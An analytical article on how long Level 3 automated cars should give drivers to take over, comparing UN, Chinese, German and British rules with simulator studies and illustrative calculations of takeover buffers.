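The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), a voluntary standard for automated driving systems, also requires at least 10 seconds between the request and the minimal risk manoeuvre, "so that the driver has sufficient time to take over the vehicle". This wording doesn't explain why 10 seconds should be sufficient. The standard requires the warning to become stronger "within a reasonable period", whereas the UN regulation requires this within 4 seconds.

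*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, will replace the voluntary one on 1 July 2027. *L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (陈, 2026), a write-up of an interview on Chinese state television, quotes Xiong Lu, head of the automotive school at Tongji University in Shanghai. Xiong singled out two requirements for Level 3 cars that developers were watching closely. Every car must have driver monitoring, and the system must give the driver 10 seconds to take over in a dangerous situation it cannot handle.

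In the 2024 standard, the 10 seconds run until the car starts to stop on its own. The new standard probably works the same way, although Xiong's description, read literally, could mean a time budget.

China most likely took its 10-second figure from UN Regulation 157, so it is probably not independent evidence that 10 seconds is right. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* reports that the draft mandatory standard refers to the UN regulation for international alignment. The 2024 standard already follows the UN text closely, with the same division into planned events, unplanned events and failures.

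#### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which has a companion in UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover automated driving systems generally, whereas Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-type roads. According to China Daily's *automated driving global code greenlit*, China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the work on the global regulation. The global regulation sets core technical requirements and covers how manufacturers manage and document safety, test their systems and monitor them once they are on the road.

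*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to Chinese and related international rules, describes a proposal from November 2026 for at least two rounds of amendments to both UN texts, with the final drafts due by January 2029. A non-binding guidance document for interpreting the texts is also under revision. The online guide adds that China's industry ministry believes GB 44721-2026, which also has further national requirements, fully covers the core requirements of the global regulation.

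#### Germany and Britain

National traffic law can require enough time for a takeover without specifying a number of seconds. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires an automated car to tell the driver to resume control with sufficient time left before it hands over. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the period after a request to be long enough for the person in charge to prepare and take control.

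Such a duty can in principle require more time for a hard takeover than for an easy one, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until an authority approves a particular car or a court examines a particular crash. In practice, the open wording of national law and the fixed minimum in the vehicle rules apply together, because a car needs technical approval before anyone can use it under either act.

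#### What the cars give

Regulation 157 largely determines the response period in Level 3 cars approved under it, regardless of manufacturer. Liang and colleagues report 10 seconds for Mercedes-Benz, which is exactly the regulation's minimum. The company evidently saw no need to exceed that minimum, or saw a disadvantage in doing so, and its choice provides little evidence of how long its customers need.

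A longer time budget would slightly reduce the automated driving available before every motorway exit. At 130 km/h, the car has to request a planned takeover 36 m earlier for each extra second in the budget.

### The case for a fixed figure

An inspector can test a fixed time budget with very little equipment. They trigger a takeover request, do nothing, and record when the warning escalates and when the car begins its stop. If the car must wait at least 10 seconds before stopping and begins after only 9, it fails. If the budget depended on the driver, the inspector would also have to check how the car had estimated the driver's state, and would need test drivers who were drowsy or absorbed in a film to the right degree.

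This argument is weaker for periods that depend only on the situation. The United Nations regulation already contains a time that changes with speed. Up to 60 km/h, a car must keep a minimum gap to the vehicle in front, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Inspectors can test this easily because the regulation lists the values and anyone can measure the speed. Testing is hard when a rule depends on something only the car can estimate, such as how deeply the driver is absorbed.

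Drivers can also learn a fixed budget. If they know the car always waits at least 10 seconds, they can put down a cup of coffee before taking the wheel without wondering whether this request gives them less time. Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track results with a countdown suggest that drivers use a deadline when they have one.

But drivers can learn only the response period this way, because the car can't control how late an obstacle appears. And a driver who gets two takeover requests a year may not remember what the manual said about them.

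A third argument for a fixed minimum is that it makes responsibility easier to establish after a crash. Cars approved under the UN regulation must carry a recorder that shows whether the automation or the driver was in control. With a fixed minimum, an investigator can check whether the driver was given the legal minimum by comparing the time of the request with the time the car began to stop. With an adaptive period, the investigator must also decide whether the car should have detected that the driver needed longer.

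That question could soon matter a lot in China. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law under which the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the automation was active, and would have to prove any claim that something else was to blame. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in September 2026 also lets courts order manufacturers to hand over complete driving data when they need it to find the cause of a crash. Under rules like these, both sides benefit from a time limit that they can check against logged data.

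A legal minimum also protects drivers from commercial pressure. A longer response period requires better sensors, lower speeds or earlier requests, all of which cost money or make the product less attractive. Without a minimum, manufacturers would have a reason to overestimate how quickly their customers can respond.

Common budgets also help researchers compare results. If one team tests a vibrating seat with a 7-second budget and another tests a spoken warning with 12, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the signal. Gold checked the 2016 model's predictions against a new experiment and four by other researchers, and most of the predictions were accurate. Such checks are much easier when experiments are similar. Comparability is a good reason to include a 7-second condition in a study, but it has no bearing on whether a car should use 7 seconds on the road.

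Most of these arguments support a guaranteed minimum, which the UN and Chinese rules contain. They give much weaker support for giving everyone the same time. If a car gave every driver at least 10 seconds and some drivers 15, an inspector could still test the minimum and drivers could still rely on it. The arguments are stronger against a car that gives some drivers less than the standard time because it estimates that they are ready.

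### Where the rules already vary the timing

Under the United Nations regulation, the timing of the request and of the car's own response already depends on what has gone wrong.

| Situation | When the car makes the request | When the car may act by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before it | Minimal risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks | On detection | Minimal risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s |
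| Driver out of the seat or unbuckled | After more than 1 s out of the seat, or on unbuckling | Minimal risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s |
| Driver apparently unavailable | After a warning of at most 15 s | Minimal risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s |
| Failure that prevents the car from meeting the rules | Immediately on detection | Minimal risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s |
| Severe failure | Immediately on detection | Minimal risk manoeuvre at once |
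| Imminent collision | No request needed first | Emergency braking or swerving at once |

A severe failure is one that affects safe operation and is very unlikely to happen, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the brakes or the power supply. The failure of a single sensor doesn't normally qualify. Manufacturers have to declare in advance which failures will make the car begin stopping immediately, so they can't decide after a crash that the 10-second budget did not apply.

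A collision counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, whether or not a response period is running. A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead can't give the driver 10 seconds at full speed, and has to start braking while the takeover request is still active.

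The rules therefore adapt to the situation, mostly by sorting it into categories, but not to how long an available driver is likely to need to take over. For example, they put a driver who is reading a book in the same category as one who is watching the traffic.

In its 2024 standard, the Standardization Administration of China went further than the UN regulation, which requires a takeover request for any unplanned event, however little time remains. If a manufacturer declares that it cannot guarantee the driver enough time in a certain kind of event, the car must not issue a takeover request and must start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The manufacturer must justify the declaration. Manufacturers therefore have to decide in advance how much time is too little for a takeover request, and 10 seconds is not the right threshold for every event.

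## When is a fixed budget too short?

A driver can respond to a takeover request before the time budget runs out and still have too little time. Someone who looks up from a film and brakes after 5 seconds has responded within a 7-second budget, but has only 2 seconds left to stop or change lanes. This remaining time is called the takeover buffer. A fixed budget is too short whenever the buffer is less than the time the driver needs to understand the traffic and finish the manoeuvre safely.

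### How a late response becomes a harsh one

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a blocked lane with a 7-second budget, and the driver decides to stop. The later the driver starts, the harder they have to brake:

**deceleration needed = speed ÷ (2 × takeover buffer)**

The speed is in metres per second, and the formula assumes steady braking.

| Driver starts braking after | Takeover buffer | Deceleration needed |
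|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5 s | 2.8 m/s² |
| 3 s | 4 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 3 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 2 s | 6.9 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 1.5 s | 9.3 m/s² |

Waiting 3 seconds instead of 2 adds 0.7 m/s² to the required deceleration, but waiting 5 instead of 4 adds 2.3 m/s². The deceleration in the last row is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. Steering is even more sensitive to delay, because a lane change of the same shape in half the time needs four times the sideways acceleration.

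A driver can also save time by skipping a step, such as checking the mirror. The lane change may still look smooth in the data unless another car is alongside.

Researchers usually look for these problems by measuring the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting something, in seconds. They also count crashes. As Liang and colleagues note in their review, drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, so the same takeover can look safe on one measure and poor on another.

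### Seven seconds in traffic

In their 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues tested how well a 7-second budget works in different conditions. They put 57 drivers, aged 18 to 72, in a fixed simulator at Delft University of Technology, with three screens showing a two-lane motorway. The car drove itself at 100 km/h. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each drive, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", because a collision was blocking the lane ahead. The driver had to pull out to the left, pass the collision and return to the right-hand lane.

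Each driver did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and one of three versions of a memory task. In the hardest version, they watched a blue box move and pressed a button whenever its position matched the one two steps earlier. The order of the conditions varied between drivers so that practice would not favour any one condition. After each takeover, drivers rated their performance and their worry about an accident, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

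| Measure | Effect of denser traffic | Effect of a harder memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Shorter | Shorter |
| Hardest braking | Harder | No clear effect |
| Sharpest steering | Sharper | No clear effect |
| Satisfaction with own performance | Lower | Lower |
| Worry about an accident | Higher | Higher |
| Feeling of having enough time | Lower | No clear effect |

The statistical test treated every takeover as if a different driver had made it, although each driver made nine, so the significance levels are only approximate. This hardly matters for traffic, because its test statistic for the hardest braking was 156 and anything above about 6 counts as significant. The effects of the memory task were much weaker.

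None of the 57 drivers crashed in their nine takeovers each, but this is only partly reassuring because the total was just 513 takeovers. Even if these were independent, a true crash rate as high as one in 170 would have had about a 5% chance of producing no crashes. The drivers had also practised for ten minutes and knew which manoeuvre to make.

#### A similar experiment with crashes

An earlier experiment in Munich, which Gold used in the 2016 thesis, had the same budget and traffic densities but much worse results. Its 72 participants travelled at 120 km/h and made three takeovers each. Half played a guessing game to simulate a phone conversation. The minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds on an empty road, 1.7 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 1.6 seconds with 20. When there was other traffic, more than about one takeover in ten ended in a crash.

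The higher speed probably explains part of the difference from Delft. The Munich drivers also had less practice and met a stopped vehicle that appeared without warning, and the simulated traffic did not let them in. This last point is one reason Gold cautions against treating crash rates in a simulator as crash rates on the road. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy, and in both experiments 7 seconds worked noticeably less well in traffic.

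Gold's combined data, from 753 takeovers by 203 people, allow a rough estimate of how much more time drivers need in traffic. In a model of the minimum time to collision, each extra second of budget adds about 0.55 seconds, while going from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre subtracts about 1.4 seconds. A driver in that traffic would therefore need about 2.5 more seconds of budget to keep the same minimum time to collision as on an empty road. This is an extrapolation, since the budgets in the data ranged only from 5 to 7.8 seconds. The model also explains only about half of the variation.

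The same data do not show that a longer budget prevents crashes. Only traffic and practice significantly predicted the 35 crashes. The model estimated more crashes with longer budgets, though this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). With so few crashes, a narrow range of budgets and other differences between the experiments, the model could not have estimated the effect of time well. Everyone studied had already experienced at least one takeover, so an owner's first request could go worse than any in the data.

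In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, denser traffic led to more abrupt braking and acceleration and a less stable path with both a 7-second and a 10-second budget. This does not necessarily mean that 10 seconds is too short. Heavy traffic is also harder for people who have been driving all along, and a budget can be long enough without making every takeover equally smooth.

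#### Is lack of time the cause?

At Delft, drivers did best when they had 5 or 6 seconds of buffer left. They were more satisfied and braked more gently than drivers with short buffers, and they reported almost no worry. The minimum time to collision and the sharpest steering did not differ significantly between buffers of 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that a 7-second budget suits simple situations and skilled drivers but can be too short in complex situations. They use these results in a rule for setting adaptive budgets.

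However, every driver had the same 7 seconds, so a long buffer meant a fast takeover. Drivers with 5 seconds of buffer had responded within 2 seconds, perhaps because they were more skilled or found that takeover easier. They might have driven well even with less time, and the slow drivers might still have driven badly if given more time. The experiment shows who struggles under a fixed budget, but not how much an extra second would help them.

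To measure the effect of a time budget's length, researchers have to change the budget and keep everything else the same. Gold and colleagues did this in 2013 with budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. Drivers given 7 seconds made fewer unnecessary stops, but their peak acceleration was not clearly lower.

### Tired, older and crash-prone drivers

Fatigue can make a budget too short because tired drivers may take over later and may drive worse once they have. *The Effect of Fatigue on Take-over Performance in Urgent Situations* (Feldhütter, Ruhl and colleagues, 2019) compared fatigued and alert drivers with a fixed 5-second budget. According to Liang and colleagues, the fatigued drivers braked harder, were more likely to choose an unsuitable first response or path, and had a higher risk of crashing. Five seconds is short for any driver, so the result doesn't show whether the fatigued drivers would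 have coped with 7 or 10 seconds.

*Asleep at the automated wheel* reports that about 30% of the drivers who were short of sleep took longer to switch off the automation after a takeover request. The mean was 3.2 seconds (SD 2.1), compared with 2.4 seconds (SD 0.9) after a long drive. The means differed by less than a second, but the standard deviation was more than twice as large for the sleepy drivers, so some of them must have been very slow.

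Tiredness does not always make takeovers worse. In one 60-minute simulated drive designed to tire people, a quarter of the participants showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep at some point. They still took over no worse at the end than a group that had stayed alert with other activities.

A fixed budget may also be too short for drivers who have just woken up, because grogginess can last for minutes. Experiments with people who are tired but awake can't show how someone would drive ten seconds after waking. A car that follows the UN regulation should detect a sleeping driver and sound a warning, but a driver who wakes, grips the wheel and looks at the road may pass the car's checks well before being fit to change lanes.

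The evidence on older drivers is more encouraging. In the Munich traffic experiment, Gold compared 36 drivers under 28 with 35 over 60. The older drivers took over about as quickly. They braked harder but stayed further from a collision, and they had fewer crashes, though that difference could be due to chance. Their hard braking looks more like caution than a sign that 7 seconds was too short.

Older drivers may still want more time. In one study cited in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, based on how the takeover felt. A budget chosen for comfort can therefore be very different from one chosen for safety, even for the same person.

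A driver's crash risk may be more informative than age. *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator study in which drivers with a high crash risk took longer to brake than those with a lower risk. A fixed budget therefore leaves the least spare time for the drivers most likely to crash.

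### How often would drivers run short?

The share of takeovers for which a fixed budget is too short depends on the distribution of takeover times and on how much time drivers need afterwards. The following illustrative calculation assumes that takeover times are lognormal, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These round numbers are close to the median of 2.4 seconds and log standard deviation of 0.48 that Zhang and colleagues' averages imply.

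A takeover runs short if the takeover time plus the time needed for the manoeuvre exceeds the budget. If a lane change takes 3 seconds, a driver with a 7-second budget must start within 4. The share who start later is the part of the lognormal curve above 4 seconds:

**share running short = 1 − Φ[(ln 4 − ln 2.5) ÷ 0.5] ≈ 17%**

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The next table shows the same calculation for other requirements.

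| Time needed after the first input | Short with a 7 s budget | Short with a 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3 s | 17% | 2% |
| 4 s | 36% | 4% |
| 5 s | 67% | 8% |

The first row counts only drivers who have not touched the controls when the budget ends, which makes 7 seconds look nearly sufficient. The 4-second row comes from an experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, where 4 seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions within a preset limit. The 5-second row uses the point at which performance levelled off in the Delft experiment. Two thirds of takeovers fall short of that standard, but nobody crashed in that experiment, so falling short usually means a rougher or more stressful takeover rather than an accident. Much of the disagreement about whether 7 seconds is enough arises because people are using different standards from the table.

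The table below shows how the result varies with conditions. It still assumes a 3-second manoeuvre and uses lognormal distributions fitted to published means and standard deviations. The first two rows come from the Munich traffic experiment and the last two from *Asleep at the automated wheel*, which timed drivers until they switched off the automation.

| Condition | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) | Short with 7 s | Short with 10 s |
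|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 2.57 s (1.02) | 9% | Under 1% |
| 20 vehicles per kilometre | 3.51 s (1.20) | 29% | 1% |
| After a long drive | 2.4 s (0.9) | 6% | Under 1% |
| Short of sleep | 3.2 s (2.1) | 25% | 5% |

With a 7-second budget, traffic and lack of sleep cause similar shares of drivers to run out of time. With 10 seconds, almost no drivers run out of time because of traffic, but one sleepy driver in twenty still does. Traffic delays most drivers by about a second, so a longer fixed budget can make up for it. Lack of sleep mainly makes the slowest responses even slower, and allowing for those would mean giving everyone a much longer budget.

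The calculation allows 3 seconds for the manoeuvre in every condition. The Delft study partly supports this, since neither traffic nor the memory task significantly changed how long drivers needed for the manoeuvre. But the drivers always had to make the same lane change, and a driver waiting for a gap in dense traffic could need far longer.

The 10-second columns are probably too optimistic because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In Gold's data, each extra second of budget lengthened the takeover time by about 0.35 seconds, so going from 7 to 10 seconds would add roughly one second. If every driver in the illustrative case took one second longer, about 4% instead of 2% would run out of time with a 10-second budget. If the slow drivers slowed down more than the fast ones, the share could approach 9%. That is still well below 17%, and some of these drivers would have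 hurried if they had needed to.

The calculation also omits people who never respond. Gold excluded one participant who failed to recognise the request. Without a further warning, a budget of 7 or 10 seconds would not have helped that driver, either in traffic or on an empty road.

### What happens when time runs out

Many simulated cars hit the obstacle if the driver responds too late, but a car approved under the UN regulation must brake once avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². At 100 km/h, that point is 2.8 seconds from a stationary obstacle. With the 7-second budget used at Delft, such a car would start braking hard 4.2 seconds after the request if the driver had done nothing.

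In the illustrative distribution, about 15% of drivers respond later than that and would find the car already braking when they reached for the controls. A budget that was too short would then usually lead to a sudden stop instead of a crash, which is much better but still dangerous if the vehicle behind is too close.

The car can reduce this risk by braking earlier. Gold describes a test with 48 drivers and a 5-second budget in which the car braked for 1.8 seconds as it issued the request. Braking at 3.5 m/s² gained half a second, and braking at 5 m/s² gained 1.1 seconds. More than two thirds of the drivers did not notice the braking, and it did not change how quickly they took over. Drivers seemed to steer more gently and, in dense traffic, crash less often, but both differences could be due to chance. The extra second is well short of the 2.5 seconds that drivers seem to lose in traffic.

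If the driver does not take over in time at a planned limit such as a motorway exit, the vehicle should come to a gentle stop, though perhaps in a live lane.

Automatic braking offers less protection on a slippery road. If the tyres can manage only 2 m/s², as they might on snow, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs a budget of 6.9 seconds just to stop. With a 7-second budget, it would have to start braking almost immediately and could not wait for the driver to respond. A fixed budget is safe in such conditions only if the car has already slowed down or does not allow automated driving there.

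The car's fallback also offers less protection once the automation has switched off, which may happen before the driver understands the traffic. In Gold's experiments, some drivers responded in time to steer but hit a vehicle in the next lane. Emergency braking for an obstacle ahead would not reliably prevent these collisions, so a driver who takes over quickly and changes lanes without looking may be in more danger than one who does nothing and lets the car stop.

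## Can a budget be too long?

Many of the drivers for whom 7 seconds is too short would manage with a longer budget, so a car could give everyone 30 or 60 seconds whenever it has that much warning of the limit. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 2.2 km in 60 seconds. Its sensors can't detect an obstacle that far away, so very long budgets are realistic mainly for planned limits, such as a motorway exit, or for roadworks reported in advance.

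Researchers often warn against overly long budgets. They argue that a driver who gets an early request may dismiss it as a false alarm, go back to the phone or stop feeling any urgency. The driver also loses some automated driving time. That loss follows from simple arithmetic, but there is much less evidence for the other three claims, and papers sometimes support them by citing experiments that tested something else.

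### Dismissing the request as a false alarm

Liang and colleagues cite a remark for the false-alarm claim from the discussion at the end of *Takeover requests for automated driving* (Huang and Pitts, 2022). The experiment in that paper compared budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, neither of which is long.

Huang and Pitts put 24 students in a simulated car that drove itself at 60 mph. About every two minutes, roadworks blocked the lane and the car issued a takeover request, 28 times for each student. With a budget of 7 seconds instead of 4, the students took control an average of 0.04 seconds later and started changing lanes at almost the same time. Their takeovers were slightly smoother, with a peak acceleration of 10.7 m/s² instead of 11.2. Every request came with roadworks, so the students had no reason to suspect a false alarm.

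The remark relies on three papers about warnings, published between 1997 and 2008, before anyone could buy a Level 3 car. The idea is plausible for a driver who is already watching the road, hears a warning and sees nothing wrong. But Level 3 drivers would find a request hard to ignore for long, because the film they are watching stops and the warning gets stronger. The worry is more convincing when requests are false, because people who get many false alarms may learn to distrust later requests.

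### Going back to the phone

The most direct test of long budgets is Tan and Zhang's (2022) *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*. They gave 30 people twelve different budgets, from 6 to 60 seconds, for leaving a motorway. Because of the pandemic, participants did the experiment at home. They played a number puzzle on their phones until a voice on the computer asked them to take over, then watched a video of the road and pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over and leave the motorway safely.

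The video then stopped, and participants answered twelve questions about their own speed and turn signal, the car in front and a car in the next lane. The questions covered what they had seen, what it meant and what they should do next. The table shows four of the twelve budgets. Takeover time here is measured up to the key press.

| | 6 s | 16 s | 30 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 4.5 s | 11.0 s | 17.0 s | 26.8 s |
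| Exits missed | 10% | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| Questions answered correctly | 64% | 84% | 75% | 67% |
| Timing of the request (1 = far too early, 9 = far too late) | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Acceptance of the system (1 to 9) | 4.5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With 60 seconds, people waited much longer, but on average they still took over with 33 seconds to spare. Budget length had no significant effect on missed exits. About one person in ten missed the exit even with a minute's warning. That is a lot, although missing an exit in a video has no real consequences.

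The share of correct answers rose up to about 16 seconds and was lower at 60. The 84% at 16 seconds is probably partly luck, since it is well above the results for 14 and 18 seconds. Tan and Zhang nevertheless conclude that awareness levels off rather than falls. Their statistical model adjusts for how much time people had left when they pressed the key, which raises the 60-second score by more than ten points. People with the 60-second budget took over further from the exit than people with other budgets, and the adjusted score estimates how aware they would have been if they had taken over as close to it.

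I would not count the lower unadjusted score as evidence that people drifted back to the game, though.

People who pressed the key with more time left generally knew less about the scene, but they also had longer to look around before the exit. If the game had been the problem, the people who waited longest should have scored worst, but they tended to score better.

Tan and Zhang also found that people's average error in judging their distance from the exit grew from about 42 m with a 6-second budget to about 306 m with a 60-second budget. But the 60-second request came about twelve times further from the exit, so as a proportion of that distance the error fell from roughly a third to a fifth.

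*Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) provides better evidence of divided attention. In this simulator experiment, 32 people each left a motorway twelve times. After the takeover request, some drivers alternated between the road and their non-driving task. Further warnings as the exit approached made this less common and led drivers to take over sooner. So some drivers do return to their tasks when they have plenty of time. This doesn't establish whether they then drive worse, and looking at a phone is reasonable while the car is still driving itself and the exit is a minute away.

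### Losing the sense of urgency

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, which shows that they feel less urgency. The delay is harmful only if they leave themselves too little time or drive worse afterwards.

Liang and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, very long buffers could make drivers perform worse, but every driver in their 2025 experiment had a 7-second budget. Most drivers wanted more time. The time left over after the manoeuvre had no significant effect on five of the six measures of performance and experience, and drivers with about 4 seconds left over braked more gently. These results show no sign of harm from spare time, but they don't cover budgets of 20 or 60 seconds.

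Some evidence favours the long budget. Tan and Zhang describe a simulator study by Pampel and colleagues in which drivers had 50 seconds for a planned exit and 5 seconds for an unexpected limit. Drivers with 50 seconds understood the situation better and controlled their speed better afterwards. The two kinds of event also differed in other ways, so the longer budget may not explain all of the difference.

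### What other experiments recommend

Wan and Wu (2018), in *The Effects of Lead Time of Take-Over Request and Nondriving Tasks*, tested budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, an unusually wide range. Huang and Pitts report that they recommended a *minimum* of 10 seconds. On that reading, the improvement had mostly levelled off by 10 seconds, and a longer budget was unnecessary but not dangerous. Liang and colleagues list the suggested budget simply as 10 seconds, which could suggest that 30 is too long.

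A long budget doesn't always produce a long delay. Takeover times in Wan and Wu's experiment stayed between roughly 2 and 3 seconds, according to the review. By contrast, Tan and Zhang's participants took almost 27 seconds when they had a minute, probably in part because they could choose when to take over and nothing was blocking the road.

The review lists eleven experiments, with the budgets each one tested and the budget it supports. Eight support the longest budget they tested or a longer one, though two of those eight tested only one budget. Researchers who stop at 7 or 8 seconds and find that the longest budget works best cannot tell when a budget becomes too long. Of the eleven, only Wan and Wu tested budgets longer than 15 seconds.

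#### Is 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h?

According to Liang and colleagues, Tanshi and Söffker found in 2022 that a 7-second budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Braking distances make this plausible. For a car that brakes at 4 m/s², the braking distance equals 2.8 seconds of travel at 80 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 130 km/h. A 7-second budget therefore leaves the driver 4.2 seconds to respond at the lower speed and 2.5 seconds at the higher one.

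But this shows only that drivers can manage with less time at 80 km/h, not that 7 seconds harms them. The advantage also largely disappears if the driver changes lanes instead of braking, since a lane change takes a similar time at either speed. Other results in the review don't support a simple rule that slower cars need shorter budgets. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at only 60 km/h, and the review reports that they suggest 15 seconds.

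In a later test, reported in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds suitable for two of three scenarios. The suitable budget evidently depends on the type of event as well as the speed.

### The inverted-U curve

Liang and colleagues combine these ideas in an upside-down U-shaped curve that shows how the outcome of a takeover might change with the time budget, for a driver who needs a particular takeover time. With too little time, the driver rushes or crashes. The outcome improves as the budget grows, reaches a peak and then slowly declines.

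The curve is a hypothesis, and its axes have no numbers. Its "outcome" combines safety, driving quality, comfort and efficiency. Liang and colleagues expect safety and driving quality to stay high after the peak, while the takeover becomes less efficient and less pleasant. The curve they expect for safety alone is therefore closer to a plateau than an inverted U.

The position of the peak depends on the weight given to each part of the outcome. Someone who cares only about crashes might choose any budget on the plateau, but someone who also counts every lost second of automated driving would choose one near the start of the plateau. Liang and colleagues propose setting the weights from design goals or participants' stated preferences, so two teams could find different peaks in the same data.

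Evidence for the downward half of the curve is weak. For the decline in drivers' experience, the review cites Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment, which compared only 5 and 7 seconds, and the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper also cites two experiments in which satisfaction rose and then fell. In one, by Li and colleagues, drivers had buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and preferred 4, though the review presents those 4 seconds as a safety minimum. The other experiment varied the gap between an early notice and the request, which is not the budget.

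Studies with much longer budgets suggest otherwise. Tan and Zhang's participants thought a request 60 seconds ahead came early, but they accepted and trusted the system more than with a short budget and found the task less demanding. Older participants in Yin and Pan's study preferred 45 seconds to 15. If longer budgets do eventually worsen drivers' experience, the decline may start well beyond 15 seconds, at least for planned limits.

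None of these experiments shows that a longer budget causes more crashes, and the hint of such an effect in Gold's crash model could easily be due to chance. A long budget could still cause crashes indirectly, by making drivers take over when they don't need to.

### Needless requests

When the limit is certain, a few extra seconds in the budget reduce automated driving time only slightly. In Tan and Zhang's experiment, people with a 60-second budget took over about 28 seconds further from the exit than people with a 16-second budget. Those 28 seconds are about 1% of the automated driving on a 40-minute motorway trip.

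A long budget can have much greater drawbacks when it is uncertain whether the car will reach a system limit, because the car has to decide whether to request a takeover earlier and with less information. A stationary car ahead may move off, or an object in the lane may turn out to be a plastic bag.

In an invented example, a car detects 100 apparent limits 15 seconds ahead, and 40 of them clear before the car is 7 seconds away.

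| | 15-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 60 |
| Requests for limits that would have cleared | 40 | 0 |

For the 60 real limits, the longer budget reduces automated driving by at most 8 seconds each, or 8 minutes in total. If the driver takes a minute to switch the automation back on after each of the 40 needless takeovers, another 40 minutes are lost, so needless requests account for most of the loss.

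These requests also affect safety, because each one makes a person stop what they are doing and take control of a moving car. If every takeover with the same budget were equally risky, the 15-second budget would have to reduce the risk per takeover by more than 40% to offset the additional takeovers. The true figure is probably lower, since taking over is easier when the obstacle has gone, but the calculation leaves out any trust that drivers lose.

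The UN regulation doesn't let a car wait to request a takeover once it has detected an unplanned event, so the manufacturer can mainly choose how sure the car must be before it counts something as detected. Waiting for more certainty uses up time that the driver may need if the obstacle is real.

Long budgets rarely coincide with uncertain limits. A car can give 60 seconds' notice of an exit because the exit's location is known in advance, and the request will be needless only if the driver changes the route. An uncertain object usually comes into view much later. The difficult cases are in between, such as a report of roadworks that may already have finished.

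### Many cars at one limit

When many automated cars reach the same limit, their takeovers can also affect traffic, because drivers who have just taken over may slow down or leave a larger gap. If the average time between cars in a busy lane rises from 1.5 to 2 seconds, the lane's capacity falls from 2,400 to 1,800 cars an hour, and a queue may form.

In their review, Liang and colleagues warn that very long budgets make traffic less efficient, but they give no figures and cite only a general overview of automated vehicles by Skrickij and colleagues. A longer budget could make traffic either less or more efficient, because people drive more of the road by hand but also take over at more widely spread places. In Tan and Zhang's experiment, the standard deviation of takeover times was 1.4 seconds with a 6-second budget and 23 seconds with a 60-second one, or about 39 m and 650 m at 100 km/h.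 Spreading takeovers over a longer stretch might disturb traffic less than having everyone brake in the same place.

TransAID, an EU-funded research project, used traffic simulations to study places where many automated cars have to hand over control. One of its ideas was to schedule the requests so that neighbouring cars would not all hand over at once. The best moment for a request would then depend on the surrounding traffic as well as the driver, and some drivers would get a longer budget than they need.

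A car that stops because nobody takes over probably disrupts traffic more than an early takeover does, especially if it stops in a live lane. A longer budget that prevents a few of these stops could improve traffic flow even if it makes every other takeover slightly less efficient.

### Two-stage warnings

A car can avoid some of these drawbacks by separating the early information from the request. In a two-stage warning, the driver first gets a notice that a takeover may be needed, which requires no action. The takeover request follows later if the limit hasn't cleared. In the invented example, the car could give 100 notices at 15 seconds and only 60 requests at 7 seconds. Nobody would take over for the 40 limits that cleared, but the notices for them would still have interrupted drivers unnecessarily.

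In one experiment on how long the gap between the two stages should be, 32 drivers tried gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds. They were best prepared with a 5-second gap, getting their hands on the wheel quickly and understanding the situation well enough. Gaps of 5 and 7 seconds led to faster takeovers than 3 or 9, and drivers found them more appropriate. Drivers who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry, took over as soon as they got the message, before they understood the scene, while calmer drivers waited until they felt they knew enough.

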